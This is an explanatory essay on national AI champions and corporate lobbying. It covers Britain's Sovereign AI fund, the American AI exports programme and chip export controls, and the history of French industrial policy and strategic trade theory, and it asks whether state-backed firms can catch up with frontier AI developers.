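# National AI champions and corporate lobbying: how they shape frontier AI policy, and the case for and against

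## What are national champions, national AI programmes and AI lobbying?

A national champion is a company, usually private, that a government favours over its rivals because it expects the company's success to serve the nation. The government may give the company money, guarantee it orders, block a foreign takeover or apply competition law leniently. Airbus, the aircraft maker that France and Germany launched in 1970 to challenge Boeing, is the standard example of a successful champion. Governments now want champions in artificial intelligence. By 2018 China had named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime as its AI champions, and in January 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that Britain needed its own Googles and Microsofts.

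AI companies pay lobbyists and spend on elections to influence the rules they work under. They often deal with the same officials on government support and regulation. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, for example, houses both a unit that invests in AI companies and the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangers.

### The terms

Favouring a champion is one instrument of industrial policy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, defined industrial policy in the *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Pro-competitive Industrial Policy* (2024) as government intervention to structurally improve the performance of key sectors. A government can do that without favouring any firm, for example by training engineers or subsidising research in general.

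The word "champion" can mean any leading company or only one that has government support. In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British investor Ian Hogarth used "domestic champion" for any global AI leader headquartered in a given country. By that definition, Google is a champion whether or not the US government ever helped it. According to the OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009), the European Commission has no objection in principle to champions that reach their position through free competition. The dispute is about companies that governments help to win.

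A national AI programme is broader than a national champion. It is a government-backed effort to build AI capacity at home through funding, computing power, equity, contracts or public research. One example is the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about $1.14 billion. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes the mission as combining state investment in computing infrastructure with support for AI tools from private firms such as Sarvam AI.

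Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, is a large part of what such programmes offer. Engineers measure it in chip-hours or in total arithmetic operations (FLOP). According to the news site 150sec, Britain's Sovereign AI fund offers a start-up up to one million hours on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, which is enough to run a thousand chips for about six weeks.

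Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI and Anthropic. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, would not count because it could only play Go. The frontier also moves, so a country that needs three years to match today's best model will still be behind it.

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run or control without depending on foreign firms or governments. This is a very demanding standard if taken strictly, and *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree. The paper uses Singh and Sengupta's four-part scheme: data, compute, models and norms (the standards and safety protocols that apply). A country may control one of these fully and rely on foreigners for another. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, wants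 a government run on AI by 2027, on a sovereign cloud, but its partners in the project include Microsoft. Sovereign AI is also broader than data sovereignty, which concerns only legal jurisdiction over personal and government data.

Lobbying is paid work to influence legislators or officials directly, and American law requires companies to disclose much of it. For example, an AI company is lobbying when it hires a former Senate aide to argue against a clause in a draft bill. This is not improper in itself, and the company may well be right that the clause is bad.

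Lobbying can lead to regulatory capture, a worse problem in which rules, or their enforcement, favour the regulated industry's interest over the public's. For example, a safety agency short of engineers might let AI companies draft the tests that their own models must pass, and the tests might turn out to be easy, even if nobody took a bribe. Economists attribute part of the danger to officials' ignorance. *Lessons from Past Industrial Policies*, a French Treasury paper by Alvarez, Gallezot and colleagues (2025), explains that officials who know no more than the firms may back the wrong technology and are easier for vested interests to capture.

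### Public capacity and favoured firms

Building a supercomputer for universities is quite different from buying shares in one start-up. The OECD roundtable's rule of thumb was that government support should stay as far from the market as possible. It reasoned that support for general capabilities need not distort competition, but that the closer a government comes to helping selected firms, the harder it is to reconcile the help with competition policy.

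One programme often both builds public capacity and supports national champions. In January 2025 British ministers told the UK Parliament, in a single statement, that they would expand the country's sovereign AI compute at least twentyfold by 2030 and set up a team to support "our national champions at the frontier of AI". The first promise seems to be about public capacity, since the response to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* included a new supercomputer to double a national resource that researchers and small firms can use.

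But a public computer can also be used to favour particular companies. When Liz Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, opened the British fund, she said that it gives the companies it works with fully funded time on the country's largest supercomputers, along with investment and fast visas. Those free hours are a subsidy to whichever start-up receives them. Whether a programme builds capacity or chooses potential champions therefore depends less on whether it buys machines or shares than on who may use what the state has bought, and who decides. It builds capacity if any laboratory that meets a published standard can apply for time, but it chooses potential champions if a committee selects the companies, even if that committee works free from political interference, as Kendall promised.

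National AI programmes also deal with foreign firms. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has signed memoranda of understanding with the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026).

### Influence in both directions

Governments usually expect some influence over what they pay for. When a government funds a company, it can attach terms, a practice known as conditionality. South Korea, for example, made its export aid depend on how well firms performed. An equity stake may give a government a vote or a seat on the board. Hogarth reported talk in 2018 of the Chinese state taking 1% "special management shares" in technology companies. A government can also write the specification for what it buys, as the United States did in development contracts that set precise and ambitious technical goals.

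The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* calls for national champions partly so that Britain will have influence over the values, safety and governance of future AI. This assumes that ministers can steer the firms they back, and that those firms will be important enough for this to make a difference.

Companies influence AI policy by informing officials, persuading them and financing politicians. Information may be the most underrated of these. In 2018 Hogarth judged that the seven largest technology companies already knew more about machine learning than any government did, and a ministry that has to regulate technology it doesn't understand will turn to people who understand it. Persuasion can even shape what a government wants. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how NVIDIA, the American chip company, promotes "sovereign AI" to governments as a route to leadership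 and security, and compares this with the oil company Aramco's role in the Saudi state's ambitions. American companies can also give money to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

These two kinds of influence strengthen each other. Officials who invest in a company, or buy from it, have to meet its managers and learn what it needs. The managers can use those meetings to explain which rules would hurt the company. By then the officials have staked public money and some of their own reputation on it, so they have reason to listen, and the help they then give keeps the company in favour. If a regulator threatens the company, it can argue that harming it would harm the country. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which Hogarth quotes, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen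 Chinese companies.

Older evidence for the loop comes from *Industrial Policies in France* (Cohen, 2007). French champions and the ministries behind them drew on one elite, whose members had attended the same schools and served in the same ministers' private offices. Cohen adds that in the 1980s Étienne Davignon, then a European commissioner, started a lobby of large industrial firms to help officials identify what was wrong with European production.

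But the loop can be broken. Hogarth predicted that Washington would bring no antitrust action against Google or Amazon because it would care more about China, but the US government later sued both companies and Facebook. Companies can also leave the loop themselves. Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract in 2018 after more than 4,000 of its employees protested. Cohen found that the more successful a French champion became, the more it wanted to be free of the state, whose interventions it had come to see as a threat to its cash and its foreign alliances.

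### From French computers to "AI Nationalism"

France had the best-known champion policy. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, French governments organised large projects in nuclear power, high-speed rail, computing and other fields, and gave them to a few big firms, often monopolies and partly state-owned. Cohen calls this high-tech Colbertism, after Louis XIV's minister Colbert. The state paid for early research, kept foreign competitors out and placed the first orders. The champion was then supposed to succeed on world markets.

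Sometimes it did. Airbus received government advances that it had to repay only if the aircraft sold, and France bought the first six in 1971, but the manufacturers, not ministers, set the project's goals. The consortium still took two decades to make an operating profit. France's nuclear programme installed three quarters of the country's current nuclear capacity in ten years.

The French government launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 to create a national computer industry, and gave up in 1975. Its chosen company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), made computers whose operating systems were incompatible with those of IBM, the American leader, and private customers did not want them. Alvarez and colleagues blame poor technological positioning and too much reliance on a few large players. Cohen argues that the state could guarantee a market for nuclear reactors but not for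 computers, because it bought few of them compared with private business. In addition, CII's shareholders wanted to sell commercial machines, while the government wanted a scientific computer free of American technology. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study of the programme's archives, adds that the government ended up as funder, entrepreneur and client, although it had meant to avoid an "arsenal" system, in which the state directs an industry as it would a weapons works.

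Cohen nevertheless considers French policy a success overall, but admits that no one knows how France would have done without it. He cites the economist Paul Seabright, who thinks governments may be no worse than markets at picking winners but are much worse at ending failing projects. In Seabright's view, national champions work better in aircraft than in computers.

By the mid-1980s most rich countries had lost enthusiasm for backing national champions. Critics pointed to capture, bad choices and the risk that rival governments would match each other's subsidies and cancel the benefit. New European competition rules conflicted with much of what France had been doing. Governments moved to measures open to all firms, such as tax credits for research, but later moved back. Alvarez and colleagues cite a count of new trade-related industrial policy measures worldwide that rose from 381 in 2009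 to 823 in 2019.

Hogarth's essay is part of this revival. He argued that machine learning would bring such economic and military advantages that states would feel forced to act. He listed what they could do, from funding research and becoming a champion's main customer to blocking foreign takeovers and nationalising firms. His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether Britain should have stopped the sale and whether it could still undo it.

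He called nationalism a dangerous path and wanted AI to eventually become a global public good, but he thought Britain should protect its own companies in the meantime, partly to give smaller countries some influence. *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024) uses his term "AI nationalism" more narrowly, for policies that hamper foreign AI, intentionally or not, and excludes those that only advance AI at home.

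Matt Clifford, who called the essay superb in his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, later wrote the fifty recommendations of Britain's 2025 action plan. According to the OECD, the government committed to acting on all of them.

### Safety and competition

Two disputes remain open, the first over whether national champions make AI safer. A government that backs a leading AI company might insist on tests and security that customers would never demand, and this is part of the British case for champions. But Hogarth expected national rivalry to speed up AI development. Critics worry that champions, which exist to compete, will add to race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work in order to finish first. A government that wants its firm to win may also be a poor judge of whether the firm should slow down. Much depends on whether public backing brings real control,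 and on whether ministers would use that control for safety if it meant losing the lead.

The other dispute is about competition. Defenders say that some firms need more capital than private investors will risk. Hogarth estimated that an independent DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018 to do what it did under Google, and he doubted that it could have raised that much at the start. The background note for the OECD roundtable found the general case for champions weak, because many mergers disappoint and protecting established firms keeps out new entrants, which produce many innovations. It was more favourable to support for new activities, which AI arguably still is. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) is warier and calls for scrutiny of any claim that such spending serves the public. A British or French champion might add a rival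 to a market that a few American and Chinese companies lead, or it might just crowd out smaller firms at home. The company asking for the money is not a reliable judge of which will happen.

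## What are governments paying for, and what do they get in return?

Governments can fund AI companies, give them computing time, buy their products or help them sell abroad. What a government can ask for in return depends on which kind of support it gives and whether the company could get it elsewhere.

### The instruments

A grant is money that the company does not have to repay. It suits work, such as building a public dataset, that private investors won't fund because competitors could use the results too. The government can specify the work and pay in instalments as the company delivers it, but has little leverage over the company after the last instalment.

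Free compute gives a start-up time on machines it could not afford to buy or rent. The company cannot spend chip-hours on salaries or advertising, so officials know roughly what they are paying for. They can also give out the hours in blocks, and could ask to test a model before releasing the next block. But universities cannot use the hours that a start-up has received. The European Union's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, will raise the same question of who gets the time.

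When a government buys equity, the company gets capital it doesn't have to repay. The government gets a share of any profit from a later sale, but a small stake gives it little control. A government that invests £10 million in a company worth £100 million after the investment owns 10%, and the other shareholders can outvote it on almost everything.

A guaranteed purchase gives the company revenue and a customer it can cite to other buyers, as the French state did for Airbus. Since the government writes the specification, a purchase is probably the simplest way for it to demand safety work. A ministry can refuse to buy a model that has not passed a given test, which gives the company a commercial reason to pass it. This works only if the ministry is a big enough customer, which the French state was not in computers.

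In a selection contest, a government supports several teams and drops the weakest after each round. South Korea has used this method to choose developers for a sovereign foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others can build products. Fixed rounds are one answer to Seabright's complaint that governments are bad at ending failing projects, because officials must drop some teams on set dates. Officials can also set conditions again at each round, since the remaining teams still want to advance. But teams will work on whatever the judges measure, so if the judges score only capability, a team has a reason to move its researchers off safety.

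Export promotion costs a government little money. Diplomats introduce the company to foreign buyers, and officials may direct it to public lenders or process its export licences faster. A licence can matter more than any grant to makers of advanced chips, because they cannot ship without one where the law requires it. The government can use licences to set terms on who owns the technology and who uses it abroad.

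### Britain's Sovereign AI fund

Britain combines several of these instruments in its £500 million Sovereign AI fund, which opened in April 2026. The fund advertises investments of £1 million to £10 million on its website, although the site's summary for search engines gives a maximum of £20 million. It will invest at any stage from a company's first fundraising to its growth years.

The fund promises "market terms", meaning it buys shares on the conditions a private investor would accept. This should keep the state from overpaying. But it also limits what the fund can demand, because a promising start-up that dislikes an extra condition can take similar money from a private investor.

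The fund has more bargaining power when it offers things that private investors cannot. Besides the free supercomputer time, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* lists visa decisions within one working day for companies that receive investment, with an initial ten free visas for researchers. The fund also promises help with access to data, early chances to sell to government, independent validation of products and "routes into new approaches to regulation".

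The free hours are a substantial gift. At an assumed price of £2 per chip-hour, the full allowance of a million hours would be worth £2 million, twice the fund's smallest cheque, and the company would not have to give up any shares for it. The fund also offers awards and contracts of up to £10 million. Kendall said the fund would also pay the legal fees of any start-up it works with that wants to become a British company.

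The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology put the fund's support for research and development at £282 million, beginning with a call for new datasets and other assets that help firms build in Britain. If that money comes out of the fund's £500 million, less than half of it is left to buy shares.

By the launch, the fund had made two investments but had named only one of the companies, Callosum, which is building software that lets different kinds of chips and models work together as one system. Six other companies received time on the AI Research Resource, the national network of supercomputers: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. They range from Prima Mente, which is in the life sciences, to Cosine, which sells defence contractors AI that runs on their own machines, cut off from outside networks. The fund was discussing supercomputer time with about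 thirty more firms.

Kendall counted five deals in which a company that received compute gave the fund a right of first refusal. When one of these companies next raises money, the fund can claim a place in the round before the company offers it to others. The state provides computing time now and decides whether to buy shares later, after seeing how the company used it. This is a sensible way to invest in firms that are hard to judge early. It could also put off other investors, who may not want to spend weeks valuing a company if the fund can then take their place.

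James Wise chairs the fund and Josephine Kant is its head of ventures. Kendall promised that the investment committee would be independent. That independence makes it harder for a minister to reward a political friend, but it also prevents a minister who is worried about one company's models from telling the committee to insist on a test. Ministers would have to write the requirement into the fund's general rules.

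In return, the government most clearly wants successful companies to stay in Britain. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor of the exchequer, said that by supporting "strategic national champions" the government could ensure that competitive companies start, grow and remain there. A minority stake is a weak way to achieve this, because its owner usually cannot stop a sale like Google's purchase of DeepMind unless the shares carry special rights. The visas and supercomputers may do more to keep a company in Britain, at least until it can afford a supercomputer of its own.

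Kendall mentioned no safety condition in her launch speech and cited the AI Security Institute only as one of Britain's strengths. The fund may still put safety terms in its contracts with companies, but investment contracts are usually private, so the public could not judge or enforce those terms.

The fund lists "Trust, Safety & Assurance" as one of its five priority sectors for investment, along with computing infrastructure, foundation models, health and scientific discovery. The UK Sovereign AI Fund argues that Britain need not build every model, because it can "define the conditions under which models are trusted". A British company that sells good tests could make other companies' models safer, but the fund can invest in such a company without requiring the rest of its portfolio to take the tests. It could do both by making an independent safety test a condition of receiving free chip-hours,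 which start-ups cannot easily get elsewhere.

### The American export programme

The main American programme helps companies sell abroad, though Washington has also bought shares in some companies. In Executive Order 14320, President Trump told the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" exports, packages containing everything a foreign customer needs to use AI. The purpose is to preserve American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

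The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required applicants to form consortia and apply between April and June 2026. Only a company with its main place of business in the United States and no foreign parent could lead a consortium. Each package had to cover five layers, each with its own nationality test. Several of these tests refer to a "country of concern", a category that Congress defined in its defence authorisation act for 2026.

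| Layer of the package | What it contains | Main rule on nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networks | The package meets the test of American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value is American |
| Data | Data pipelines and labelling systems | No provider from a country of concern, or under its control |
| Models | AI models and systems | Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model |
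| Security | Protection of the models and systems | As for data; the applicant must also describe its privacy and security measures |
| Applications | Products for fields such as health care, law or defence | As for data |

Under the rules, a package with less than 51% American hardware can still win approval. A group may also offer a foreign open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, if an American company adapts, secures and supports it. But the model's developer cannot be from a country of concern, which presumably excludes Chinese models.

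Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. By then the administration was calling AI "Super Intelligence", and the programme had become the American SI Exports Program. Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, several of them leading more than one, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

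Salesforce, which sells business software, leads one of the consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package in which Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud system, runs on American infrastructure and another product, Informatica, manages the data. Customers use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which run on models from Salesforce and other companies. Salesforce said its technology already supported government work in more than 30 countries, so the programme also serves companies that already export.

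American officials will offer the packages to foreign buyers from what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls a "menu". A designated group may receive introductions to foreign governments, priority when officials review its export licences, and referral to federal agencies that provide finance. The International Trade Administration does not guarantee a licence or a loan, and it can still help competitors outside the programme.

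A second route opened on 30 November for groups that form around a single deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the customer wants, so the route should suit smaller firms that cannot assemble a complete package.

### Who are the "national champions"?

Shortly before the November announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name more than two dozen companies as AI "national champions". Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* relayed the report, which named NVIDIA, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as likely choices. It described the same benefits as the export programme: faster licences, support overseas and access to federal finance. However, the 33 consortia do not appear to be the champions, because three days after the Commerce Department named the consortia, Stan wrote that the champions had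 yet to be named.

The programme's rules define a "National Champion Enterprise" as a foreign firm that provides the models, or the largest share of the hardware, in a package for its home country. A French model company could be the champion in a package for France, but not in one for Germany. The Commerce Secretary may allow such a firm only in exceptional cases, after deciding that it serves American interests. Including one might make an American package easier to accept for a government that wants some sovereign AI, since a domestic company would supply part of it.

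The programme is also less selective than the word "champion" suggests. The International Trade Administration set no limit on the number of groups, did not rank them, and promised to approve every proposal it found to be in the national interest. One company may join several groups. Approval seems to depend on meeting a standard rather than beating competitors, which is much milder than the French practice of giving a whole industry to one firm.

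But "the national interest" is a vague standard. Officials weigh four considerations without a fixed formula, and after approval they decide case by case how much help each group receives. A company with good access to those officials could do much better than an equally qualified competitor. In their applications, companies can say which federal support would be most useful to them, and the examples given include loans, equity investment and "export-control engagement". They can also mark commercial information in their proposals as confidential, so the public may never learn what some of them asked for.

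The four considerations are compliance with the programme's rules, the aims of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity. None mentions testing a model's capabilities or behaviour. The national security item includes "other risk-mitigation considerations", which an official could read broadly enough to ask for such a test, but applicants don't have to plan for one.

Cybersecurity gets more attention. Applicants have to describe their protections and the standards these meet, such as the cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Good security helps AI safety because a thief who copies a dangerous model can remove its safeguards, but it doesn't address a model that is dangerous even if nobody steals it.

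The US government wants market share. William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said in the International Trade Administration's announcement of the call that the programme would help to build the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values". If American packages came with strong safety standards, export promotion would spread those standards to every country that bought one. But the published criteria require only security standards, so companies would do further safety work only if they chose to or another law required it.

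### Export licences as a condition

The strictest American terms are in the export controls. On 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department named the consortia, new limits on chip exports took effect under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Commerce Department runs both the export programme and, through this bureau, the export controls.

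Under the older controls, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. The rule now requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that rents large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, because it did not think they posed the same threat.

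Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only pre-approved organisations.

American companies get favourable treatment. Chips for a company headquartered in the United States need no licence in the five countries that the bureau named, as long as the company meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for the licence that a Malaysian firm would need. The difference has a security reason, since Washington can supervise American companies more easily. It also gives a commercial advantage to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, both of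 which the Wall Street Journal expected to be among the champions.

The new controls also make the export programme more valuable to companies that still need licences, because faster review matters more when more exports require one. The same department now decides which exports need a licence and which groups get priority when they apply. This gives it considerable power to set conditions, and gives companies a strong reason to lobby it about both decisions.

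The U.S. Department of Commerce sometimes deals directly with a foreign government. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement that allows the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips to Qatar. One such agreement could be worth more to American chip companies than many years of grants on the scale of Britain's fund, at no direct cost to the U.S. Treasury.

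The November rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and which nobody ever enforced. According to Holland & Knight, this removed a control on the export of model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model. The new controls therefore mostly govern who may use American chips. They could slow a Chinese competitor that wants to train a dangerous model, but they do not require an American company to show that its model is safe before selling it abroad.

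## Can a national champion catch up with the leading AI companies?

Current levels of public support cannot buy a British or Indian company as much computing power as the largest American firms have. A champion might still follow close behind them, because matching last year's models costs much less than developing the next generation. Whether this is worth the money depends on the government's aim, such as winning export markets or protecting itself against losing access to foreign AI.

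### Why back a firm at all?

The oldest argument for supporting a national champion is that infant industries need temporary help. A new producer has high costs because it lacks experience, and established foreign rivals can undersell it before it improves. Temporary help gives it time to learn by doing, so its costs fall as it produces more. An AI company, for instance, learns from each large training run how to keep thousands of chips working together.

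A national champion's early losses don't alone justify using taxpayers' money. If only the company will profit from what it learns, private investors have a reason to fund those losses. The case for a subsidy is stronger when other firms benefit too. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) points out that the first firms to enter a new market show later ones what the costs and demand are. If a French start-up discovers that hospitals will pay for a medical model, competitors can copy the idea without sharing the cost of finding out. Investors therefore put too little money into such discoveries, and a subsidy can correct this.

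Sometimes two investments are each profitable only if the other goes ahead. Nobody wants to build a large data centre without a customer, and an AI developer can't serve its users without a data centre. Juhász and colleagues note that a government may not need to subsidise such investments. It can bring the two firms together, or guarantee their investments and pay nothing if they succeed.

Knowledge spillovers help one country more than others only if the knowledge stays there. Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, doubted that most of it does, since a firm can take apart a foreign product as easily as a domestic one. He thought knowledge was most likely to stay local when it spread by personal contact, as in Silicon Valley. In AI, anyone can read a published method, but much of the skill of training large models belongs to people who take it with them when they change jobs. A country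 could therefore gain even from a champion that fails, if the champion's engineers stay and start other companies.

### Boeing, Airbus and two subsidies

James Brander and Barbara Spencer developed a different argument, strategic trade theory, in the early 1980s. Some world markets have room for so few producers that those producers earn more than a normal return on their capital. A government may be able to move these extra profits from a foreign company to a domestic one.

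Krugman explained the idea with an invented example. Boeing and Airbus must each decide whether to build a 150-seat aircraft. All the buyers are in other countries, so each side's national interest is its own firm's profit minus any subsidy. A firm that has the market to itself earns 100, but if both enter, each loses 5. The table gives Boeing's profit first and Airbus's second.

| Who builds | No subsidy | Europe pays Airbus 10 | Both governments pay 10 |
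|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms | −5, −5 | −5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Only Boeing | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 110, 0 |
| Only Airbus | 0, 100 | 0, 110 | 0, 110 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Boeing has a head start and can commit first. Without subsidies, it builds the aircraft, and Airbus stays out because earning nothing is better than losing 5.

Now suppose that before Boeing commits, Europe promises to pay Airbus 10 if it builds, whatever Boeing does. Airbus would earn 5 with Boeing in the market and 110 without it, so it will build in either case. Boeing can see this and stays out, since it would lose 5 by building. Airbus earns 110, of which European taxpayers paid 10, so Europe is 100 better off. America loses the 100 that Boeing would have earned.

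But the US government can promise Boeing the same subsidy. Each firm then earns 5 even if the other builds, so both build. That profit includes a subsidy of 10, so America and Europe each lose 5 overall. Without subsidies, America would have gained 100 and Europe nothing.

Either government could now cut its losses by withdrawing. If Washington cancelled its subsidy while Europe kept paying, Boeing would leave the market and America would end with 0 instead of −5. But each government would much prefer the other to withdraw, and the winner is whichever can convince the other that it will never stop paying. Seabright accepts in *National and European Champions* that governments' usual reluctance to end projects can be a strength for a firm like Airbus, which needed its rivals to believe that it would stay.

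Krugman thought real subsidy contests could be worse. European governments bought telephone equipment from their own national firms, so no firm reached the scale the whole European market would have allowed. Each country was arguably better off protecting its firm than being the only one that didn't, but all would have gained if none had. He therefore defended free trade as a rule of thumb that governments could agree on and check, though he conceded that it was not always the best policy in theory.

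### How well AI fits the theory

AI has the high fixed costs that the theory depends on. A developer pays to train a model before selling anything and can then offer the same model to millions of customers, although each answer still uses some compute.

But the market has room for more than one firm, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell frontier models. Krugman cites work by Ignatius Horstmann and James Markusen on markets that can support four or five firms. In such markets, free entry removes most of the extra profit, and a subsidy mainly lowers prices for foreign customers.

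It is also unclear how large the profits from AI will be. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 because of their AI investment. Together with Microsoft, they lost $900 billion in market value after announcing their results. Google's cloud revenue had doubled in a year, so the profits may still come. But a government that backs a champion to capture those profits is taking a risk that worries even the leading companies' shareholders.

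The theory also works only if the foreign rival leaves, or at least holds back. Macmillan's *High-Technology Export Subsidies*, a textbook treatment of the aircraft game, includes a case in which Boeing stays. A subsidy of 25 then brings Airbus a profit of 20, leaving Europe with a net loss of 5. AI seems much closer to this case, since it is hard to imagine Google abandoning its models because Britain has given a start-up £10 million.

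Officials would also have to know how the companies compete. Krugman cites a result by Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman that, in a market with two firms, the best policy is an export subsidy if the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, but an export tax if they compete on price. AI companies do both, since they commit to data centres years ahead and then undercut each other's prices. A ministry could therefore subsidise a firm whose exports it should tax under this theory.

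Krugman assumed that nobody at home wanted the aircraft, whereas British companies would use a British model. If subsidies make AI cheaper or better, domestic users gain, so the net loss of 5 in his example overstates the harm of subsidising a champion. However, some of the subsidy will leave the country. A champion that buys NVIDIA's chips passes public money to an American supplier, much as Airbus did when American components made up a third of the value of its first aircraft.

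### The cost of reaching the frontier

The largest award of free compute from Britain's Sovereign AI fund is a million chip-hours. A modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the award provides about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is roughly 350 times as much as the British award provides.

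A national champion would need about 350 million chip-hours to match Grok 4's training, or 160,000 chips running for three months. At an assumed £2 per chip-hour, this would cost £700 million, which is more than the whole fund. That sum would cover one training run on the scale of a 2025 model, but no failed experiments or salaries.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make capital investments of $720–740 billion in 2026, or about $2 billion a day, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spend the equivalent of Britain's £500 million fund in about eight hours, and of the IndiaAI Mission's budget in about fourteen. Their spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. At that growth rate, a national programme that doubled its budget every year would hardly gain on them.

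Much of this money pays for computers that serve customers rather than train models, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in one respect. Even if only a tenth went to training, though, that would be more than a hundred times the British fund.

A medium-sized country would remain far behind the leading AI companies even if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as the United States spent on NASA in the mid-1960s. Juhász and colleagues report that this share was 0.7%. For Britain, whose economy is worth about £3 trillion a year, it would be £21 billion a year. That is forty times the size of Britain's fund, but less than 4% of what the four American firms are investing. The European Union's economy is more than five times as large as Britain's, so a joint programme with the same share of GDP might reach a fifth of the firms' investment, but the member states would have to agree on which company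 should receive the money.

However, following is much cheaper than leading. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model. That is less than three times Britain's largest award, although the figure excludes earlier experiments and the cost of owning the chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which was built on V3 and came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI had shown the first version of o1 only four months earlier.

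### DeepSeek and Aleph Alpha

DeepSeek was not on China's list of AI champions. Such a list can only include companies that already exist, and Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023, after the 2018 list, with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Alibaba, which was on the list, also went on to make strong models, so the officials' choices were not all bad.

Seabright argues that one of the two main advantages of private finance is that projects can come from anywhere, including from people without political connections. He cites a study by Bart Hobijn and Boyan Jovanovic, who found that new firms drove almost all of the American stock market's recovery in the 1980s and 1990s. If those firms had needed public support, he argues, established companies would have taken much of it. The Chinese state did help DeepSeek indirectly, because its universities trained many of the company's researchers.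 A government can fund this training without knowing which company will hire them.

Germany's best-known candidate was Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that many Germans hoped would rival OpenAI. In 2023 it announced funding of more than $500 million. By 2024 it had stopped competing to build the largest general models and turned to helping companies and public bodies use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, had concluded that having a European language model was not enough of a business.

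Aleph Alpha's retreat is weak evidence that officials choose badly, because German industry provided most of its money. But the company could change course within about a year, which would have been harder if a minister had promised voters a German model at the frontier. Seabright sees this readiness to stop as the other advantage of private finance. He cites a study which found that half of the growth in labour productivity in British manufacturing between 1980 and 1992 came from productive plants replacing unproductive ones.

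### The record of industrial policy

Economists long thought that industrial policy had a poor record, because the industries with the most subsidies often grew slowest. Juhász and colleagues use a simple model to show why this is weak evidence. Without help, an industry grows at (1 − θ)A, where A is its productivity and θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how severe its market failure is. A subsidy s raises this to (1 − θ(1 − s))A, minus a cost that rises at an increasing rate with the subsidy. A sensible government gives the most to the industries with the worst market failures, but the cost keeps it from cancelling those failures completely. The most subsidized industries therefore still grow slowest, which can also happen when a government only wants to reward its friends.

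Newer studies avoid the problem by using accidents of history, and their results are more favourable. Napoleon's blockade of 1806 to 1813 protected some French regions from British cotton more than others. The better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity, and these regional differences persisted after the blockade ended. South Korea's drive into heavy industry raised output and productivity in the industries it favoured and helped the industries that bought from them. Protected North American shipbuilders moved from wooden to metal ships, but there is little sign that they became competitive on world markets.

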